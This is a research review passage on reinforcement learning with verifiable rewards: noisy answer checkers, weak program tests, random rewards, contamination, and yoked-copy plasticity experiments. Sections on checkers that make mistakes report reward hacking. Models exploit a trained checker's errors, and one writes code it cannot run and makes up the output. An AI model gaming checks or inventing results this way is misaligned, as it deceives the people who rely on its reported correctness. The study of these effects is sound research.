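The comparison behind these gains comes closest to equal compute, since POPO made exactly as many attempts as GRPO, took at most 14% longer and used no second model. On Countdown, POPO made 205,000 attempts, while DAPO needed 877,000 to reach about the same accuracy. DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, led GRPO by ten points, whereas Lian found that dynamic sampling brought no benefit on the same game with a smaller model.

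POPO's update depends only on whether answers passed, although some of those answers came from an earlier version of the model. POPO does not address the argument against discarding uniform groups, because the model still learns nothing from them. Dropping these groups without replacing them barely improved on GRPO, much as Khatri and colleagues found, so POPO's benefit seems to come from learning more from each mixed group.

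### Rewarding the path to the answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, treat failure and success differently. In the first stage of training, the model makes eight attempts at a problem. If fewer than half pass, the program discards them and asks for eight new attempts at a version with sub-questions, which a teacher model wrote in advance. The checker knows the answers to the sub-questions, but the model doesn't. With m sub-questions, an attempt earns

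R = 0.5 · L/m + 0.5 · [1 if every answer is right, otherwise 0]

where L is the number of sub-questions answered correctly before the first mistake.

An all-wrong group can now produce a signal if the new attempts get different distances along the chain. The reward still comes entirely from checked answers, but a right final answer can earn less than a wrong one. With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets only the second one wrong earns 0.125, even though its final answer is right. An attempt that gets all four right but the final answer wrong earns 0.5. This reduces the reward for lucky guesses, but it also penalises a valid solution that takes a different route from the teacher's.

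The second stage returns to the original problems. A wrong answer earns 0. For a right one, a judge (GPT-4.1-mini) labels each of the N steps as useful, mechanical, redundant, needless backtracking or an error, and the reward is

Q = (share of useful steps) · Π_k (1 − λ_k · r_k) · 1/(1 + 0.5 · ln(N + 1))

Here r_k is the share of steps with label k, for each of the other four labels, and the penalty λ_k ranges from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors. A 20-step solution with 65% useful, 20% mechanical, 10% redundant and 5% wrong steps earns about 0.25. A 10-step solution with the same mixture earns 0.28.

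When every answer in a group is right, the update therefore depends on style, including brevity. Any right answer with a useful step still gets a higher raw reward than a wrong one. But GRPO then divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If seven right answers score 0.28 and the eighth scores 0.25, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get alongside seven right ones under the ordinary reward.

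Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems from each of two collections and tested it on four benchmarks in mathematics and science:

| Training | DAPO-Math: accuracy | DAPO-Math: tokens | Big-Math: accuracy | Big-Math: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| First stage | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
| Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

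Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. On DAPO-Math, training with the same sub-questions but rewarding only the final answer gave 57.6%, so checking the sub-answers seems to matter much more than the hints in the prompt. The comparison with GRPO matches the number of updates but not the amount of computation. Each problem below the threshold takes 16 attempts instead of 8, and the teacher and the judge add more computation. GRPO with twice as many attempts on hard problems would have been a fairer baseline.

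The second stage mainly made solutions shorter and clearer. Experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and preferred the full method's solution to GRPO's in 141 of them. The preference for one style may also have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. On the 15 problems of the first 2025 AIME paper, the number solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 14 after the first stage to 12 after the second. But Liu and colleagues found a smaller drop on the second paper and none on the 2024 problems.

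## Answer checkers and program tests that make mistakes

Unlike the perfect checker assumed so far, real checkers sometimes fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. The *false-fail rate*, b, is the probability that a correct answer fails the check, and the *false-pass rate*, a, is the probability that a wrong answer passes. If b is 14%, about six in seven correct answers earn the reward, so the reinforcement in R1-Zero's training that looked continuous is actually intermittent.

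### How often checkers are wrong

Mathematics checkers mostly make mistakes by rejecting correct answers written in a different form from the known answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the known answer was 448/15625 and the checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number.

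Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong model's answers to questions from four training datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. On average, the checkers passed only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the share of wrong answers that passed could still be higher than 1%. If a model is right 80% of the time, 1% of the passes can amount to 3.5% of its wrong answers.

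*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that failed a common checker were correct. The false-fail rate b, which is the share of correct answers that fail, can be much lower, so this result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' figure. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and b is 14%, correct answers make up 36% of the failures.

Some checkers reject correct answers because of trivial differences in form. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Models don't produce these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for training. DAPO's developers avoided most such problems by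 using questions with whole-number answers, but checkers can still misjudge whole numbers. One of Xin's checkers allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

Program tests more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover everything a program should do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Among an untrained model's programs that passed these tests, 15.3% failed a larger set of about 105 tests per problem. The larger set makes mistakes too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in training but failed the larger set, and found that only 48% were definitely wrong.

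*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software. A deliberate search for wrong fixes that pass the tests found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests, not the rate at which ordinary wrong fixes pass. Writing new tests can make things worse. In the same audit, 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote rejected the correct fix.

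A checker is right to pass a lucky guess if the reward is for correct answers, but Gupta and Joshi point out that this counts as a false pass if the reward is for valid reasoning. Comparing answers more accurately cannot stop blind guesses from sometimes passing on multiple-choice questions.

### The contingency that remains

With these error rates, the contingency between correctness and reward is

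ΔP = P(pass | correct) − P(pass | wrong) = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

For a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, ΔP is 0.85 instead of 1. False passes lower the contingency by rewarding wrong answers, much as the free water in Hammond's experiment rewarded rats that had not pressed the lever. False fails lower it by withholding rewards for correct answers.

Suppose the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and on nothing else about the attempt. If p is the true success rate, the average reward is

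(1 − b) · p + a · (1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b) · p

The gradient of the constant a is zero, so the average update before any rescaling is (1 − a − b) · ∇p. Errors of this kind shrink the average update but don't change its direction as long as 1 − a − b is positive. If this factor is zero, the reward is unrelated to correctness, as with fully random rewards, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, derive the same factor for language models that act as judges.

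The random part of the update doesn't shrink with the signal, so it takes roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many attempts to get an update as clear as one without errors. That is about twice as many when the contingency, 1 − a − b, is 0.7, and 25 times as many when it is 0.2.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this, because errors also change the spread of the rewards. For large groups, the share of GRPO's error-free average update that remains is:

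| True success rate | 20% false passes, no false fails | 20% false fails, no false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 89% | 41% |

The contingency is 0.8 in every cell, but false passes do much more damage on hard problems and false fails on easy ones. This may help to explain why false passes did more damage in a code-generation experiment by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. The model in that experiment failed most problems. With a contingency of 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 without errors.

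Training can work even when many rewards are wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces the average contingency to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the contingency was 0.4. A positive contingency only ensures that the average update points in the right direction, so training can still fail.

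### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to compensate for errors. The *backward correction* replaces the checker's reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Correct answers, which pass 80% of the time, then receive an average reward of 1, and wrong answers, which pass 10% of the time, receive an average of 0.

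The *forward correction* needs only the false-fail rate, b. It multiplies the gradient of each passing attempt by b and of each failing attempt by b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The multiplier then averages 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The model learns by moving away from wrong answers, which on average is the same direction as moving towards correct ones.

GRPO's usual standardisation within each group would cancel both corrections, because they only shift or rescale the two reward values. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values without standardising them within the group.

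It is hard to tell why the corrections help. With a leave-one-out baseline, the backward correction is the ordinary leave-one-out advantage divided by 1 − a − b. The forward correction is the original reward minus a fixed baseline of 1 − b, so the model also learns from groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Runs with uncorrected rewards, the same baselines and no standardisation would show whether knowing the error rates helps.

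In their main simulation, Cai and colleagues added 10% false passes and 20% false fails. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training without errors. After uncorrected training on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With the forward correction, it scored 74.2%. A contingency of 0.7 should not cause such a loss, which suggests that the uncorrected run was unstable.

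They also trained with the errors that real checkers make. In two of the methods, a small language model rechecked a random 10% of the answers that failed the rule-based checker. One method used the results only to restore missed rewards, and the other also used them to estimate b for the forward correction. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
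|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule-based checker with rechecks | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| The same, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Rechecking alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, so the gain does not seem to come from the restored rewards. Rechecking also restored few rewards. For the smallest Qwen model, it changed the reward of only about 2% of attempts.

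The poor results with the judge are consistent with its errors. On 500 MATH problems, the rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones. In one case, the judge accepted a response that left the answer box empty.

### How groups magnify errors

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which can turn a rare grading error into a large update. Suppose the model never solves a problem, but each wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing. About 15% of groups of 16 will then contain both passing and failing answers. In nearly all of these groups, a single wrong answer passes and gets an advantage of +3.87, while the other 15 wrong answers get −0.26 each. GRPO would make the same update, equally often, on a very hard problem that the model solved correctly 1%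 of the time.

When the model can't yet solve a problem, DAPO's filter discards the groups that the checker marked correctly and keeps those in which it passed a wrong answer. Filtering gives these groups no more weight relative to other problems than they have in plain GRPO, but every group that remains for the problem rewards a wrong answer. Methods that choose problems by success rate can make a similar mistake, since an unsolved problem with a false pass looks like one the model has started to solve.

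Even when the overall error rate is low, many of the passes on hard problems can be false. For example, if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, with a at 1% and b at 14%, more than half of the passes are false. Zhang observed something similar in training with groups of eight. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model, every passing program failed the larger set of tests, so all the positive advantage went to those programs.

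False fails can hide successes in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, a rule-based checker reported no correct attempt for 50% of problems, but rechecking with language models reduced this to 35%. The model had therefore solved another 15% of the problems at least once but learned nothing from those successes. On easy problems, a false fail can instead make a correct answer look worse than the others. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct but the checker fails one because of its form, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87.

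If the checker's errors were independent, such contrasts would be very common. With b at 14%, 91% of groups of 16 would be mixed even if every answer were correct. The true share is probably lower, because the model often writes its answers to one problem in the same form, so the checker wrongly rejects them together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, although the difficulty of the problem may explain part of it.

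### When the model can learn what passes

Random errors let a different wrong answer pass each time, so their effects on training cancel out on average over many groups, but the effects add up if the same wrong answer always passes. Egashira and colleagues call an error *systematic* when it depends on the question and the response, for example on whether a certain word is present, so that a model may learn to trigger or avoid it.

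When false passes are systematic, the reward still depends entirely on the model's output, but it depends on whether the output passes rather than whether it is correct. The average update therefore follows the gradient of the probability of passing. The formula 1 − a − b still gives the contingency between correctness and reward at any moment, but the false-pass rate a can rise as the model learns what passes, so a measurement taken before training is a poor predictor of the outcome.

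Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the checker made no errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Learning was also mostly just delayed when the checker consistently rejected certain kinds of correct answers, because the models could change how they wrote their answers. When it rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

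Systematic false passes did lasting harm in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct value, almost every attempt was passing by about step 50. In most groups, all attempts then received the same reward, and learning stalled at a lower accuracy. When the checker accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo.

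Other runs rewarded any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model added the word and went on doing mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% without checker errors. The difference depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at first and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step prevented most of the harm from stalled learning, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

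A checker that classifies answers more accurately can still be worse for training. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained a similar model specifically for checking. It was better at classifying a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained learned to exploit its mistakes, and accuracy peaked at 55.6%. The risk is greater when a model judges its own answers. Dash and colleagues found that such a model became too lenient, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

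### Coding models trained with weak tests

Zhang studied the effect of errors that already existed in a public set of tests by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with GRPO, rewarding it for passing either the original tests or a larger set. Both conditions used the same problems, random seeds and amount of computation.

Over five seeds, the models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained with the larger set. On 292 other problems, all scored with the larger set, they did 0.20 points worse, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but hardly affected how well the models did on the other problems.

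The models also do not seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests did not grow during training, and untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Sixteen attempts per problem before training were enough to predict which problems would have false passes. On the problems flagged this way, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others.

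The way GRPO compares programs within a group may partly explain this. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, they get the same advantage, so the update favours neither over the other. The update favours only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, and such groups did not become more common in 400 steps. Two other small models gave similar results, but a larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to pass the tests in ways that these models never used.

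## Rewards that do not depend on the answer: random rewards and yoked copies

A checker that decides by coin toss passes half of the wrong answers and fails half of the right ones. If a and b are these two error rates, the contingency between correctness and reward, 1 − a − b, is zero, so the policy-gradient rule should leave the model unchanged on average. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with coin-toss rewards, and its score on a standard benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points.

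### Five rewards for one model

Rulin Shao's group (not the DeepSeek team of Zhihong Shao, which introduced GRPO) started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already trained on a great deal of mathematical text. Each training step used 64 questions with 16 attempts at each, divided among eight updates. The runs differed in what earned a reward of 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model began at 49.4% and improved as follows:

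| Reward | What earns 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is independent of everything in the response. The wrong-answer reward has a negative contingency with correctness, since a right answer never earns it. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. To earn this reward, a response must also contain an answer that the program can read, so the reward partly works like the format reward.

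When the probability of a random reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%, accuracy fluctuated at first but still rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains a reward, so each step's learning comes from roughly one arbitrary attempt, to which GRPO gives an advantage of +3.87.

Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved much only when rewarded for correct answers, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model took over 100 training steps to benefit from the random reward.

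### How a coin toss can move the weights

When the reward is random, an attempt's advantage averages zero whatever the attempt contains, so over many groups the updates that raise and lower each token's probability should cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance once the model has changed during a batch. With an ε of 0.2, only negative advantages still affect a token whose probability has risen by more than 20%, and only positive ones affect a token whose probability has fallen by more than 20%.

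Clipping therefore pulls each token back towards its probability at the start of the batch, but the effect depends on that probability. A token at 0.02 can move between 0.016 and 0.024 before clipping applies. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward pull never applies. Likely tokens should then gain on average, and the model should do more of what it already tends to do.

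Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping causes the gain from random rewards by avoiding clipping in three ways, and on average the gain disappeared. But two of the three ways used only an eighth as many updates. With the third, removing clipping from the code, results varied so much between runs that some still reached high accuracy.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues support the view that the algorithm is responsible. When they trained the same model on random rewards using RLOO and another method that follows the true gradient, accuracy stayed flat. With GRPO, it rose on one random seed and fell on another. They also tested the algorithms without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options. GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not.

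Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. But this calculation compares only absolute sizes. The unclipped part points in a random direction each time and largely cancels over hundreds of updates, while the small bias from clipping adds up, so the ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it appears. Their training runs are stronger evidence, although results vary so much between runs that a handful can point either way.

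Chen and colleagues think that what matters is how good the model already is. A Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, though around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy collapsed. With clipping it improved by a comparable amount. To explain this, they consider a group of G attempts of which n are correct. A true reward would give the correct attempts a total of

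n(G − n)/G

above the group mean, while a random reward gives them zero on average, so the formula measures what is lost. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if eight attempts are correct and 0.94 if fifteen are. A strong model therefore has little to lose. But the loss is just as small when only one attempt is correct, and a small loss is not a gain, so the argument doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

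Whichever proposed mechanism is correct, a random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so whatever raised the score must have been in the model, or in the way it was tested, before training began.

### Writing code without running it

Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. The training raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

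If those two accuracies had stayed the same, the extra code would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. This estimate assumes that the model did not simply use code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, which suggests that code does help. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

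Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models. But accuracy fell to almost zero when Egashira and colleagues rewarded the same word while training a different Qwen model on decimal sums, so strengthening a habit helps only if the habit suits the model and the task.

Code cannot be the whole explanation. The format reward stopped helping when answers with code could no longer earn it, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well on MATH-500 with this restriction as without it. Shao and colleagues found that discouraging endless repetition, another weakness of the Qwen2.5-Math models, also raised their scores. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task where it almost never wrote code before or after training. It proposes that the outcome depends on how strong the model already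 is at the task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts.

The starting score was also unusually easy to raise. Replacing the default instructions with "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin filler text, raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, close to the 70.8% it reached after training with coin-toss rewards. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among several studies whose gains they think came partly from measuring the original model badly. A reader of the LessWrong version of their critique, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, objected that a better test might raise the trained model's score just as much. Settling this would require testing both models in the same improved way.

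### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a less flattering explanation, which is that Qwen had seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. In one example, with only 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B saw "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the missing condition about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. With 60% of the text, the results were:

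| Model and benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems date from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 was released. The contrast between the two benchmarks is hard to explain unless Qwen's training text contained many MATH-500 problems. Similarly, Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems exactly, but none of the 2025 AIME problems.

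The results on new problems also fit this. On the 2024 AIME, Shao and colleagues measured gains of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 points from rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in its training data. Rewarding accuracy steadily improved the model until it scored higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced little or no improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains.

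However, the arithmetic experiment changed more than contamination. An exact match was almost impossible on answers with many decimals, so the accurate reward was graded by closeness instead of being 1 or 0. Long sums also give a model less room to benefit from a better style of reasoning, or from writing code that it can't run. The result therefore shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but not that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network, but it treats any question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what it tries to explain.

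The explanations can also combine, because a memorised answer is a series of likely tokens and, if Shao and colleagues are right, clipping favours likely tokens. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they state that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in ability. The conference version recommends including such rewards as a control.

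That control affects how to interpret many experiments with verified rewards, since Qwen2.5-Math models and these benchmarks are common in the field. For example, the REINFORCE run by Xiong and colleagues more than doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That rise is weak evidence that the model learned from the link between answer and reward, because correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Comparisons between two methods that start from the same model are more reliable, because both can get the gain that does not depend on correct rewards, although one may get it sooner.

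### Dogs that could not stop the shocks

The coin toss is also an imperfect control because it changes the number of rewards as well as what they depend on. A model that improves from 50% to 80% correct earns rewards more often when they depend on its answers, whereas a fair coin rewards half the answers throughout. Yoking, as in the 1983 rat study, removes the difference in number.

The best-known use of yoking grew out of an accidental finding. According to *From helplessness to controllability*, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, exposed dogs to 64 pairings of a tone and a shock. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier, which other dogs learned easily.

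Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, looked for the cause in a 1967 experiment with pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner's panel did nothing, and the partner's shocks stopped when the first dog pressed, so, as *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* explains, both dogs received the same number, duration and pattern of shocks. A third group received none. In the barrier test a day later, the dogs that had controlled their shocks learned to escape as well as the dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not.

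Seligman and Maier called this *learned helplessness* because they thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed the explanation, arguing that passivity is the normal response to long shocks and that the other dogs had learned they had control. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* describes a rival view in which unpredictability causes the harm. Control and predictability are hard to separate in this design, since a dog that ends a shock itself also knows when it will end.

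In 1964, Russell Church pointed out a flaw in yoking. The two dogs differ, and the length of each shock depends on how the dog in control reacts, so the shocks are fitted to that dog and not to its partner. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. With language models, both members of a pair can be exact copies.

### Two copies, one set of rewards

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports this experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone. The model played a text game in which it gave two answers, each A or B. Schulz first taught it to answer BA, then made the copies. Training changed only parts of the last four of the model's 28 layers.

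In Experiment 1, each copy played 512 times, in batches of eight:

- The *contingent* copy earned a reward with probability 0.9 after BA and 0.1 after anything else, so ΔP for BA was 0.8.
- The *yoked* copy received its twin's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered, so ΔP was zero.
- Both paid 0.2 whenever they began with B, which stood for the effort of pressing the panel.
- Both also practised the answer AB in a second game, with identical updates.

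Training used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, without the clipping that can favour likely answers. Across eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The yoked copies did so in 634 and most often chose AA, which avoided the penalty.

Schulz then tested how fast each copy could learn something new. Each copy kept only its weights, started with an empty prompt and a fresh optimiser, and trained for 32 updates on a version of the game with new symbols. Separate runs rewarded each of the four possible sequences. To score a copy, Schulz calculated its expected reward minus the cost at several points in this training, averaged the results, and subtracted the starting value.

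The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked copies (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. A head start does not fully explain the advantage, because when the new target was a repeated answer, such as AA in the old symbols, the contingent copies began behind and were ahead by about 10 points of probability after four updates. Both kinds of copy had reached the same level by update 16, so control over the reward changed how fast they learned but not their final performance.

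The difference was 3.02 points with eight other starting models and 3.90 with Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times as large. The difference was smaller, and could have been zero, when the new target matched the AB sequence that every copy had been practising. Schulz calls the speed of later learning *plasticity*, which differs from goal-directedness. Neither this experiment nor the coin-toss experiment tests for goal-directedness, because neither includes anything like a devaluation test.

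### Benefit or damage

A gap between twins could mean that control helped one or that its absence harmed the other. To find out, Schulz added *reference* copies that practised the second game but learned from no rewards at all. The differences in later gain were:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
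| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies did about as well as the copies without rewards, so the difference between the yoked copies and those with control is mostly a benefit of control. This fits the 2016 account better than the original one, in that the learner with control is the one that learns something. But it does not reproduce the result in dogs, where yoked animals did far worse than those that had received no shocks. The yoked copies also learned to avoid the penalty, which could have hidden some harm if it helped them later.

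Control over the rewards had also changed which answers the copies practised. Schulz therefore trained further copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers, in the same order but without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, or 88% of the 3.81-point benefit. Practising one answer consistently seems to account for most of the effect in Experiment 1, whether or not a reward follows it.

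### The same answers, different rewards

In Experiment 2, Schulz gave both copies of each pair the same practice by writing all the answers in advance and training both copies on them. Every batch of eight plays contained BA exactly twice, and exactly two plays earned a reward. In the contingent copy, the rewards went to the two BA plays. In the other copy, they went to two plays chosen without regard to the answers. No answer was penalized.

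The later task was also less like the old one. It had three options and required three answers in a row, and the copies learned it by imitating the correct sequence instead of by reward. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies' probability of producing that sequence rose by 8.67 points more than their twins', and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. The 4.02 points in Experiment 1 are points of reward on a different task, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The contingent copies also started 2.92 points ahead. The measure subtracts that lead, but a higher starting probability can still make the probability rise faster.

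The policy-gradient rule shows what else differed between the twins. With two rewards in a batch of eight, a rewarded play gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and an unrewarded one −2/7 = −0.29. In the contingent copy, BA gets +0.86 every time. In the other copy, any play has a one in four chance of a reward, so its average advantage is

¼ · 0.86 − ¾ · 0.29 = 0

One copy therefore received 64 updates in the same direction, while the other received 64 of about the same strength in directions that mostly cancelled out. Schulz acknowledges that the benefit may come from consistent training rather than specifically from rewards that follow the answers. The imitating copies in Experiment 1 also suggest this, since they were trained consistently without reward and kept most of the benefit. A useful further test would reward answers according to a rule that changed every few updates, so that rewards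 still depended on the answers within each batch but the updates had no consistent direction.

Schulz reports reference copies only for Experiment 1, so part of the 8.67 points could come from damage to the copies that had no control over their rewards. Those copies' random rewards mostly went to sequences that the starting model had learned not to produce, and reinforcing unlikely answers changes the weights a lot.

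### An advantage that the answers do not show

A test of the copies' current answers would not have revealed which one would learn faster. Schulz looked for the difference in the weights, using the fact that for small changes

change in outputs ≈ J · (change in weights)

where J, the *Jacobian*, lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. From a copy's starting answers and its J, Schulz simulated the whole of the later training in Experiment 1 without carrying it out. The simulation predicted advantages of between 3.08 and 5.39 points for the four target sequences, and the real ones were between 3.27 and 5.39. If both twins kept their own starting answers but had the same J, the predicted advantage almost vanished, and if they swapped J, it changed sides. The contingent copies had therefore become easier to change, at least in the ways the new game required. Why training on consistent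 rewards should do this is still unknown.

It is unclear whether the effect would appear when training a reasoning model. The games had four possible answers rather than responses thousands of tokens long, the rewards reinforced a rule the model already followed, and training lasted only 64 updates. In Experiment 1, the contingent copies answered BA so reliably that most batches contained no other answer, so the reward could do little more than maintain that habit.

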